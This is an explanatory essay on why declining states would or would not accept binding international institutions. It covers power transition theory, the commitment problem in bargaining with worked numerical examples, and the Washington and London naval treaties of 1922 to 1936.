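# International institutions that states would accept after losing relative power

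## Signing a treaty while expecting to weaken

International institutions are the treaties, organizations and standing rules by which states limit what each may do. The states that create an institution write its rules to suit the power they hold at the time, but the balance of power later shifts. A state that expects to lose ground has to ask whether it has any good reason to bind itself, and what kind of institution would give it one. Governments faced this problem over battleships in 1922 and atomic energy in 1946, and researchers now raise it about advanced artificial intelligence.

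Suppose a leading state expects to be second in twenty years, and its likely successor proposes a treaty under which both sides cap the same class of weapons and a joint council settles disputes. For the first decade or so, the cap mostly restricts the leader, because it is the state that could have built more. The leader benefits later, when the cap restrains a stronger neighbour, but only if that neighbour still honours the treaty when it could break it with little consequence and the leader can no longer pressure it to comply. If the leader refuses the treaty, its lead will shrink anyway, and in twenty years the other state will set the terms.

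In *Bill Clinton's Remarks at the Asia Society Annual Dinner 2003*, the former US president weighed much the same choice. He granted that a country with America's power had a good argument for going its own way, since every agreement takes away some freedom of action. But he also raised the prospect of "an increasingly lonely world where others eventually would catch up". He twice qualified American primacy with the words "at least for the time being".

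### The vocabulary

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, defined power as the military, economic and technological capabilities of states. He left out morale and leadership, which he thought were often impossible to calculate. Relative power is those capabilities measured against other states', so a state can lose it while growing richer every year. Suppose that when two states sign a treaty, the leader's economy stands at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rival's stands at 50 and grows by 6 per cent. The rival draws level after about eighteen years. In year twenty the figures are roughly 149 and 160, so the former leader's economy is about half as large again as when it signed, but smaller than its rival's. A declining state is one that expects its relative power to fall, and a rising state is one that expects its relative power to grow. The expectation matters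 as much as the figures because governments rely on forecasts when they decide whether to sign.

A hegemon is a state strong enough to dominate the others in its system and take the largest part in writing the rules. Britain was the hegemon after the Napoleonic wars, although Gilpin adds that no state has ever completely controlled an international system. A hegemonic transition occurs when another state replaces the strongest one. The change can be slow, and Gilpin counts an interregnum of twenty years between British and American leadership.

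"Institution" is a broader term than "organization". In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) define an international organization as a formal body based on a treaty, with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles had only two parties, so it does not meet that definition. It still bound both states, and it is an institution in the sense that matters to a declining state.

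A state's outside option is the best result it can get without the agreement, whether by acting alone, forming a rival body, racing or fighting. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower bargaining with other states that hold vetoes. Because the superpower can act anyway, alone or with an ally, it can reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though these usually fall short of what it wants most. A declining state's outside option gets worse every year, so it can probably get better terms today than in ten years.

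Exit cost is what a state loses by leaving an agreement or breaking it. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) found that states which withdraw look riskier to investors, are less likely to win a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, and find other states less willing to sign later treaties with them. The material losses, measured for economic organizations, were limited on average. But governments choose when to leave and will tend to do so where they lose little, so that average is a poor guide to what the states that stayed would have lost by leaving.

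Lock-in means making present rules or shares hard to change, so that they outlast the power of the states that set them. Requiring every member's consent to amend a treaty has this effect, because any one member can block a change. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, treats lock-in as a main reason the victors of great wars build institutions, and notes that weaker states might prefer to wait for a better deal if they expect the hegemon to decline.

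### Two accounts of how power changes hands

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. He described world politics as a hierarchy led by one dominant state, with other states more or less content with the order it runs. According to Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, the tension in Organski's account arises because industrialization lets some countries grow faster than that order adapts. The danger is greatest when a large challenger is both near parity with the dominant state and dissatisfied with its place. Both conditions matter because a contented state may overtake without a war, and a dissatisfied one that is far behind can do little about its grievance. The theory contradicted an older belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. It also suggests a role for institutions, which can hardly change growth rates but may be able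 to change how satisfied a rising state is.

Gilpin assumed that states weigh what they would gain and lose by changing the international system, which is in equilibrium when no powerful state expects to gain from trying. States then grow at different rates, while the rules, the division of territory and the ranking of states by prestige (their reputation for power) stay roughly where the last settlement put them, and so keep serving the states that were strong at the time. The gap widens until some state expects to gain more than it would lose by changing the system. Gilpin allowed that states might adjust peacefully, but he thought that the principal mechanism of change through history had been hegemonic war, a war that decides who will govern the system and whose peace settlement starts the cycle again. He presented this as an untested generalization from history, not a law. He was wise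 to be cautious, because the Soviet Union gave up its position at the end of the Cold War without a great war and, as Ikenberry points out, with remarkably little resistance.

Organski traces war to a challenger that dislikes the existing order. Gilpin gives more weight to the declining state's fear, which may lead it to fight a preventive war while it is still ahead. An institution that reassured only one of these states would leave the other with its motive for war.

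A declining state also has options other than a treaty. According to Gilpin, it can raise taxes or exact tribute, innovate to restore growth, attack the rising state before it grows stronger, or expand to a frontier that costs less to defend. It can also retrench by dropping commitments, sharing burdens with allies or making concessions to the rising state. He thought concessions were the most difficult form of retrenchment, because allies see them as a sign that their protector is weakening and seek terms elsewhere, while rivals try to take advantage. A government might therefore reject a treaty with good terms simply because signing it would signal the state's decline.

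Delaying concessions makes this problem worse, as Gilpin illustrates with the historian E. H. Carr's account of the years between the world wars. While Germany was too weak to press its demands, Britain and France had no incentive to meet them. By the time Germany could press them, the concessions on offer no longer satisfied it, and it saw the offers as a sign of weakness.

### Signing, staying and complying

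Debates about declining powers often conflate whether the declining state will sign a treaty, whether it will stay in it, and whether the rising state will comply once it is the stronger one.

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty compares what it could get without the treaty with what it expects to get from it, allowing for the risk that the other side will later break its word. If that risk is large enough, the two sides can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to conflict. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

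There is a good deal of evidence on whether states stay in international institutions, and it suggests that the declining state, which has the most to fear from a broken promise, is also more likely to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, and found that states losing relative power were more likely to withdraw. They argue that such a state sees its bargaining strength at a peak and uses its most drastic tool while it still works. A rising state has reason to stay and renegotiate later.

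States usually use withdrawal to bargain, though. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms of international mail. It won lower costs, particularly in comparison with China, and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that do leave come back. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, twice, and a third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. Earlier in 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful of those are among the 90 or so formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to.

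The same pattern probably holds for security treaties, but the effects are less likely to be mild. A country can miss some years of UNESCO and pick up where it left off, but a country that spends those years outside an arms treaty can build what the treaty forbade. More encouragingly, the two researchers saw no systematic link between how much authority an organization has and whether members leave it, so strong obligations need not drive states away.

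Counts of withdrawals do not measure whether a rising state complies. Such a state can remain a member in good standing while it reinterprets the rules, delays its obligations or ignores a ruling. It also has strong reason to behave well while it is still the weaker party and expects its position to improve, so good conduct in that period is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger.

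The questions need separate answers because a clause that helps with one problem can worsen another. A free right to leave makes signing safer for a nervous government but also makes it easier for every member to leave. A permanent veto may persuade a declining state to sign and stay, but also give a rising state a grievance that grows with its economy.

### Leaders, and followers who fear being left behind

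A state in second or third place may also expect to lose relative power, either because the leader will pull away or because a fourth state will pass it. It then faces the same problem as a declining hegemon, but has less to offer in exchange for a guarantee and less to fall back on if talks fail.

A state can even rise against one rival while declining against others. In Gilpin's history, Germany before 1914 is the rising challenger whose battle fleet alarmed Britain. But the historian Niall Ferguson, whom Chadefaux quotes, argued that Germany had lost the arms race or believed it was losing, and that this belief "persuaded its leaders to gamble on war". Germany was gaining on Britain, but its leaders thought that time favored the combined armies of France and Russia. A treaty that dealt only with the balance between Germany and Britain would not have addressed the fear Ferguson describes.

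### What a treaty can hold in place

Negotiators can lock in rules, shares or the right to revise, and these age differently.

A rule such as a ban on a type of weapon applies to every state in the same terms, whichever states were strong when it was signed, and this helps it last. It can still constrain the rising state more than others if only that state was about to become able to build the weapon.

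Shares, such as votes in a council or the tonnage of warships each navy may own, are more exposed to shifts in power because the parties normally set them by the balance of power when they sign. In the example above, the two states might have split the votes two to one to match economies of 100 and 50. Twenty years later, the votes are still split two to one, but the economies stand at 149 and 160, a mismatch that politicians in the rising state will easily notice.

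A treaty's revision rules determine how its other terms can change. They cover who may propose an amendment, how many parties must agree, whether the treaty expires and whether the parties must meet to review it. A declining state could give up votes year by year but keep a veto over amendments, which may be more valuable. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews among all the members, so that they can raise grievances before anyone leaves. A declining state, however, can expect a stronger partner to ask for more at each review. But if the treaty allows no revision, a rising state that wants different terms can only apply pressure, leave or break the treaty.

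### The test for each case

Useful questions about any historical case are what the other parties offered the declining one, what made the offer believable, and whether they honored it when power shifted.

An offer might consist of money, votes, a veto or a limit on the rival's forces. It is usually more believable if the rising side gives something up at once than if it only promises to behave. Chadefaux stresses that scrapping a weapons programme or pulling troops back from a border changes what a state can do later, while a promise does not. Tension between India and Pakistan eased after both withdrew troops from their common border in October 2002. Such steps can also be too small or too late. France ordered its troops ten kilometres back from the German border on 30 July 1914 and was at war within days.

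An arrangement counts as having held only if power shifted while it was in force, because otherwise it was never tested. If the declining state abandoned the agreement, the arrangement failed just as much as if the rising state had breached it.

Britain's dealings with the United States before the First World War are a useful test case. By the 1890s Britain had more commitments than it could defend. It settled a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana along the lines Washington wanted and in effect accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. In return it got peace in the Western Hemisphere and could concentrate its strength against Germany. The arrangement held as American power passed Britain's, and Gilpin counts it as a rare success for appeasement and the foundation of an alliance that fought two world wars. It is less clear why the arrangement was credible. No joint institution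 backed it, and the main reason may have been that the two countries soon had a common enemy. Britain also negotiated intensely over naval building with Germany, whose fleet was the immediate threat, but the two reached no compromise.

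## Why promises fail when power shifts

Britain and Germany could both have spent less on battleships if they had agreed on naval limits. Many political scientists now analyse war in the same way, as a failure to reach a bargain that would have left both sides better off. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) trace this view to the mid-1990s. They report that, in widely used textbooks, it has displaced an older view in which states simply seek victory.

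*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why two governments would fight a war that both know is wasteful. Part of its answer concerns states that expect to weaken. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell) later showed that the same logic applies to a wide range of conflicts, from surprise attacks to coups.

### The deal that both sides should prefer

Fighting uses up money, lives and territory, so the two sides have less to divide after a war than before it. In Fearon's example, two people are bargaining over $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an equal chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each of them, because a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth $50 and the fight costs $20. Any split that gives each person more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

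Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both states then prefer any peaceful division that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war. This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes are often an obstacle to agreement, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. He notes that Mafia families apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell argued that two states that both want an indivisible prize could hold a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, and both would gain by avoiding the losses of war. But the loser of the lottery would still have an army, and no court could make it accept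 the result.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's view by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan. The other reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets.

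The distinction matters because sharing information is one of the easier things for an institution to do. It helps when governments misjudge each other, but the truth can also be worse than they had believed. Powell points out that Britain became more confident about Hitler's aims during 1939, and that this made it more willing to fight.

### A promise that both sides know will fail

Gilpin described declining states that attack while they are still ahead. Fearon thought this left something unexplained. The rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to buy off its rival with concessions now and more later.

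A declining state has little reason to trust a rising state's promises of generous treatment later, because no higher authority can enforce agreements between states. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand a share that matches its new strength, and the declining state will give way because fighting would by then be worse. Both governments can foresee this. The rising state may sincerely offer generous future terms, but the declining state should count only on what its rival will still find worthwhile to give. The rising state must make any further concessions now, and there is a limit to what it can hand over at once. If the coming shift is large and fast enough, the most it can offer is worth less to the declining state than fighting at today's odds.

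Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. It can fear this without thinking badly of the rival's motives, because any government in the rival's position would be tempted to use its new leverage.

Fearon illustrates this with Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise not to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pushed somewhat harder without provoking a war, and so would have been tempted to. Fearon judged such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he did not think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

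The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight tomorrow rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to fight today. But that threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would mean starting a losing war.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose two states divide a pie of size 1 today and another pie of size 1 tomorrow, and care equally about both. The pie could be territory, trade or influence. Either state can start a fight, and the winner takes everything from then on, but fighting destroys 10 per cent of it. The declining state's probability of winning a fight is 0.9 today and will fall to 0.1 by tomorrow.

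If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.9 chance of winning 0.9 of each of two pies, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. The fight is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18 to the rising state. Together they expect 1.80 out of a total of 2, so the fight wastes 0.20. A peaceful division of 1.70 and 0.30 would leave both better off.

If the two states fight tomorrow, the rising state will have a 0.9 chance of winning 0.9 of the one remaining pie, an expected value of 0.81. It will accept nothing less, so the declining state can get at most 0.19 tomorrow. Even if the rising state offers the whole pie today, peace is worth at most 1.19 to the declining state. That is 0.43 less than fighting now, so the two states cannot reach a peaceful deal.

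If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the rising state can expect 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from fighting tomorrow. That leaves up to 0.64 for the declining state, so peace can give it a total of 1.64, just above the 1.62 it would get by fighting today. Whether it gets that much depends on who sets the terms tomorrow. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, which here is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The declining state's total from peace would then be 1.54, so it would fight today. Rules about who proposes and who must consent could therefore determine whether a moderate shift ends peacefully.

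Powell states the general condition. Let M<sub>R</sub> and M<sub>D</sub> be what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting now, M′<sub>R</sub> what the rising state can secure by fighting next period, and B everything there is to divide. If the states do not discount the future, bargaining must break down when

M′<sub>R</sub> − M<sub>R</sub> > B − (M<sub>R</sub> + M<sub>D</sub>).

The left side is the growth in the rising state's power, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63 and the right side is 0.20. The difference is the missing 0.43. With the smaller shift, the left side is 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, which is less than 0.20, so a deal is possible.

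Some other changes to the example also alter the result:

| Change to the example | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can yield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 | 1 + 0.19 = 1.19 | Fight |
| Chance falls only to 0.6 | 1.62 | 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 | Peace possible |
| Chance falls to 0.6 and stays there for two periods | 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 | 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28 | Fight |
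| Fighting destroys 30 per cent | 0.9 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.26 | 1 + 0.37 = 1.37 | Peace possible |
| Fighting settles only today's division | 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.00 | 1.19 | Peace possible |

A longer future gives the declining state more years of weakness to fear, while the compensation it can receive today stays the same size. This explains the row with a third period, which may be surprising because theorists of cooperation usually argue that states behave better when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Tingley likewise concludes that when one side expects to grow stronger, war becomes more likely as the chance that the two will meet again rises. Under Powell's condition, if very patient states have a long future ahead of them and fighting destroys a tenth of the pie, bargaining fails when the chance of winning shifts by more than about 11 percentage points in one period.

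### What "fighting" can stand for

Powell applies the same condition to any costly step that lets one side lock in a share of future benefits, not only war between states. Examples include a coup, a civil war or a law designed to constrain the next government. For a state considering a treaty, such a step could be refusing to sign and building weapons while it is ahead, or setting up a rival organization.

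Alternatives to a treaty usually destroy less than a war does, so smaller shifts in power can prevent agreement. If the alternative wastes only 2 per cent of what the states are dividing, patient states can fail to agree over a shift of little more than two percentage points per period. A declining state may therefore give up a treaty over a shift in power too small to make it go to war.

But the alternative to a deal also has to secure a lasting gain. In the table's last row, the fight decides who gets today's pie but leaves the rival free to grow, so the declining state does better by taking a deal. Many real alternatives also bring only temporary gains. A state that stays out of an arms treaty and builds more ships may get its way for a few years, then face the same rival after spending heavily. The commitment problem is most severe for a state that believes it could stop its decline by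 acting now.

Staying armed is also expensive, and the expense can push a government towards war even when deterrence works. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely. He feared that it "would either drive us to war" or end in some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state compares the cost of a war with the cost of deterring its rival forever. An arms limit that both sides keep would weaken this motive by reducing the cost of deterrence.

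### Making up the missing 0.43

To prevent the fight in the original example, an institution would have to guarantee the declining state 0.62 tomorrow on top of the whole pie today. The rising state would keep 0.38, which is a small share for the stronger party but more than twice the 0.18 it could expect if its rival attacked now. The rising state therefore has its own reason to want a guarantee that will later bind it.

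One way to provide the guarantee is to raise the penalty for leaving. Tomorrow the rising state could get 0.81 by fighting or 0.38 by keeping its word, so the penalty must be at least 0.43. If it could get 0.91 through threats alone, leaving its rival only 0.09, the penalty would have to be at least 0.53. Either penalty is more than half of what the state could win by fighting. States that have left economic organizations have suffered limited material losses, so probably few existing institutions could impose a penalty this large.

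Another option is front-loading, or compensating the declining state now, while the promise can still be kept. In the example, the rising state has already given up all of today's pie, so it would have to find another 0.43 elsewhere, perhaps in cash, territory or concessions on another issue. The compensation also has to be hard to take back once the rising state is stronger, which makes money already spent on paying off debts safer than a border province.

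The two states can also limit or slow the shift. On the most favourable terms, peace is possible if the declining state's chance of winning a war tomorrow is at least 0.58. Slowing the shift helps because the declining state can collect compensation at each stage. Under the 11-point threshold for very patient states, a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would have to take at least eight periods.

These measures work better together, because limiting how far power can shift reduces the penalty needed to deter a breach. If an arms limit stops the fall at 0.4, the rising state's option of fighting tomorrow is worth 0.54 and peace can yield 1.46. The gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.16, and a much weaker penalty would close it.

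### Trading in power itself

All of this assumes the shift is fixed, but the rising state can choose to become less threatening. Fearon briefly raised this possibility, and Chadefaux modeled it. In his model, each offer divides both the disputed territory and the resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. He proved that the two states then never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

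The example shows why a rising state might agree to give up military capability. Suppose it gives up enough to keep its rival's chance at 0.6, and the rival accepts today's pie and 0.62 tomorrow. The rising state gets 0.38, the same as under an institution that enforced a promise, but no enforcement is needed because the state has made itself too weak to profit from breaking the promise.

States have bargained in this way for centuries. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. When Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, Russia looked for ways to compensate it, and in 1772 Russia, Austria and Prussia took territory from Poland. This preserved the balance among the three at the expense of Poland, which was too weak to resist. A gentler example is the European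 Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German heavy industry under a common authority. In Chadefaux's view, its advantage was that it let the German economy grow while giving France early warning of any attempt to rearm.

He also suspects that such cases are more common than they look. A government that expects alarm abroad may quietly build less, leaving no negotiation for historians to find. This is plausible but hard to test, because the state may instead have built less to save money.

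Chadefaux identified several conditions under which the remedy fails. Some capabilities cannot be given up in small steps. A state can scrap ten ships out of thirty, but there may be no halfway point between having no nuclear weapon and having one, so every available concession is either too small to reassure the rival or too large to accept. A state cannot hand over other capabilities at all, such as experience, morale and technical knowledge. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because they count for little without material forces. This argument is weaker for a technology that needs few materials once people know how to build it.

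States often want the things that make them strong for their own sake. Economic growth, for example, pays for hospitals as well as armies. Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. He finds that in such cases bargaining can break down if a rising and a declining state value the future differently, particularly if the rising state is less patient, because it will not make large sacrifices now for future peace.

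Territory raises the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War. Powell discusses a model in which such concessions usually do not lead to war. If each small transfer shifts power only slightly, the declining state never finds it worthwhile to fight, but it loses its territory piece by piece. War comes when a single transfer, such as that of a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. If fighting destroys a tenth of the value at stake, the odds must shift by about 11 points to make war certain, the same threshold as before.

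A rising state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others, and Chadefaux shows that it may prefer war with the first to losing leverage over the rest. A new government can also undo a bargain if its leaders value military strength for its own sake. Chadefaux's main result comes from a model with only two periods, in which the rising state has no time to rebuild what it gave up. Real states can rearm, so the value of a disarmament agreement depends on how long rearming would take and how soon others would notice.

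### Shifts that a state chooses and may hide

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes his work with Alexandre Debs on the causes of large power shifts. Economic growth rarely changes the balance of power quickly. Most large, rapid shifts follow from a government's decision to invest in military strength, and a government can choose not to invest.

The two researchers argue that peace always prevails if the rival can see that decision perfectly. In the example, a state that openly began a programme to cut its rival's chance from 0.9 to 0.1 would provoke an immediate attack and be left with 0.18. The state knows this, so it would not begin. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether a state is investing.

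Even a small suspicion of secret arming may be enough to make a declining state attack. Suppose the state would get 0.85 in each of two periods, or 1.70 in all, if its rival were not arming. If the rival were secretly arming, the state would get 0.85 today and at most 0.19 tomorrow, or at most 1.04 in all. Fighting now is still worth 1.62, so the state does better to attack once it thinks the chance of secret arming is above about 12 per cent. At that level of suspicion, nearly nine attacks in ten would fall on a rival that was not arming.

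An honest rising state thus has a strong interest in opening itself to inspection. Inspectors need not punish anyone, provided they report early enough for the other side to act. Inspection helps much less with shifts that come from ordinary economic growth, which everyone can already see. Debs and Monteiro treat such shifts as rare, which is probably right for sudden ones. Over several decades, though, growth can change the balance of power as much as any weapons programme, and a state deciding whether to join a permanent institution has to think that far ahead.

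### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

A declining state would want guarantees that last as long as its weakness. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) explains why such guarantees are hard to negotiate even when the parties could enforce them.

James Fearon modelled cooperation between states in two stages. First the states bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each holding out for the one it prefers and losing the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. Once one of them gives in, they carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat. Enforcement is easier when states care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and lose more if cooperation collapses. But the more states care about the future, the more each values getting its preferred deal, and the longer it will wait for the other to concede.

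For states with the same discount rate r, the expected delay, if they do not settle at once, is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between the better and the worse deal, and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are what each state loses per year without an agreement. Fearon takes a case in which the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the states agree within that year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount by only 2 per cent, the same formula gives an expected delay of five years.

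These figures come from the slowest outcome in a model that allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can agree on something in between, and Fearon concedes that it is theoretically unclear whether longer horizons still cause delay when compromise is possible. His simpler point, that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last longer, seems likely to hold. States may settle sooner if the agreement will expire, which is one reason to limit a treaty's duration. They may also settle sooner if they do not yet know which of them a rule will favour, which theorists call a veil of uncertainty.

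Delay hurts a declining state more than the model implies, because in the model neither side's power changes while they wait. A state whose alternatives to a deal get worse every year cannot hold out as long as a rival whose prospects are improving. Yet accepting poor terms quickly would defeat the purpose of signing early.

Terms that favor one side too heavily carry a different risk. Fearon found that an even division is the easiest to enforce between two equally powerful states, because the state with the smaller share of an uneven deal has more reason to break it. He measures power by how little a state loses when cooperation stops, and a more powerful state is less willing to accept a deal that disadvantages it. If two states divide votes two to one when they sign, that division may need little enforcement at first. As the rising state comes to depend less on the agreement, the penalty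 for leaving has to grow to keep the same division in place.

His model also limits what one can infer from treaties that states have kept. Governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so the treaties they sign are disproportionately ones they expected to be able to enforce. A good record of compliance with those treaties is weak evidence about how a rising state would treat a treaty that nobody could enforce against it.

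## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

A government can accept poor terms more easily if it knows they need not last. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battle fleets and let any of them end the limits after about fifteen years. Britain had long had the strongest navy, but it accepted equality with the United States, which could outbuild it. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than either. The limits on battleships held for the full term, and Japan then ended them at the earliest date the treaty allowed.

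### The terms

The treaty, printed in the State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), gave each country a total tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so dividing a country's total by 35,000 gives the number of full-sized ships it allowed.

| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio | Full-sized ships | Ships kept in 1922 |
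|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 | 10 |

The French and Italian limits were each exactly a third of the American one, so the ratio should be 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, although histories often give the last two figures as 1.75.

These limits governed replacements, and the fleets were to reach them gradually, so Britain gave up first place in steps. At first it kept 580,450 tons against America's 500,650. Once each country had finished two new ships and scrapped some old ones, Britain would still have about 6 per cent more.

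With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship before 12 November 1931. The United States, Britain and Japan also had to dispose of every capital ship that the treaty did not list, including those under construction. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force in August 1923 to make these ships useless for war, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. There were no inspectors, and governments only had to tell each other the dates and dimensions of new ships. That was probably enough to reveal a new battleship, which takes years to build, though a government could still lie about the ship's size.

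In the Pacific, the three largest powers agreed to build no new bases or fortifications in most of their island territories. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and several island chains for Japan. Hawaii was exempt. Singapore was also exempt because it lay a few hundred miles west of 110° east, where the British part of the freeze began.

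### What each country expected without a treaty

In 1916 the US Congress had authorized ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and many were under construction when the conference opened. Without a treaty, Britain faced a building race against a richer country to which it owed large war debts. The treaty ended Britain's naval lead but kept it from falling behind the United States. The American offer was believable because the Americans scrapped hulls they had already paid for, and replacing them would have taken years. Chadefaux modelled this kind of concession.

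How much Britain gained depends on whether Congress would otherwise have paid for the ships. The reference entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* attributes the conference partly to domestic pressure to cut spending. The United States did not build up to its treaty limits in smaller warships until after Congress voted to do so in 1934. Britain may therefore have made concessions to secure restraint that American taxpayers would have imposed anyway. But it could not have known that in 1922, and a treaty is a firmer guarantee than public opinion in another country. The United States kept to the agreement, though it never had a strong incentive to break it.

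Japan's position was weaker. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships as America but only 18 per cent of its gross domestic product. A limit of 60 per cent therefore gave Japan slightly more than it had, and over three times what the relative size of its economy would suggest. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that limits on Japan's fleet would also shrink the American fleet that threatened it.

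His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, agreed that America could build almost without limit, but he thought war with it was inevitable and wanted at least 70 per cent of its tonnage. The two men disagreed about whether the war would come. A cap on American building was worth more to Japan than a few extra ships if it could avoid war, but if it could not, it needed the strongest possible fleet on the first day, because it would lose any building race that followed.

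The freeze on bases helped settle the argument in the minister's favour. An American fleet sailing from Hawaii would have to travel more than 3,000 miles to reach Japan, with no strong base at the far end. A Japanese fleet with sixty per cent of the American tonnage was much more effective near home, so the freeze gave Japan some local security that the ratio alone did not.

France and Italy had less to bargain with. Italy gained equality with France, which it might not have achieved by building ships. France disliked that equality but could not afford a naval race after the war. Both could start some new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931, while the other signatories had to observe most of the pause in building.

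### From London to the lapse

Any party to the treaty that thought new circumstances had affected its naval security could call a conference, but amendments needed every party's agreement. The United States was to call another conference after eight years to consider technical developments. The limits ran until 31 December 1936 and would continue unless a party gave two years' notice. One country's notice would end the treaty for all five, and they would then have to meet within a year.

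The 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so competition moved to cruisers. In April 1930 the parties signed a second treaty in London to address this. Its first article extended the pause in replacing capital ships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan did better in these classes than in battleships, with equality in submarines, but this did not satisfy its navy. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, resigned in protest, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had backed the treaty.

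Japan invaded Manchuria the next year and gave notice of leaving the League of Nations in March 1933. On 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, two days before the earliest deadline for doing so. It asked for a common upper limit in place of the ratio, and when the others refused, it left the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a further treaty that March. The treaty kept the 35,000-ton ceiling and reduced the largest guns to 14 inches, but the reduction depended on the other Washington powers joining, and Japan stayed out. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits lapsed. That November Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was far above 35,000 tons.

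### What the time limit did

One reading is that the treaty set the date of its own collapse, because every navy knew from 1922 when it might be free to build and could have designs ready. Finke (2026) raises the same worry about a fixed term for limits on AI in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

The date matters less than this reading suggests, because the Washington treaty's limits would have continued after 1936 if no government had given notice. The termination clause explains the timing, but Japan ended the limits because of its expansion in China and the rise of the treaty's opponents in its navy.

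The other reading is that the treaty's limited term made Japan's consent possible. Japan's navy resisted even a ratio that Japan could end in fifteen years, and a permanent one would have been much harder to accept. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the Japanese government never had to decide on a permanent ratio.

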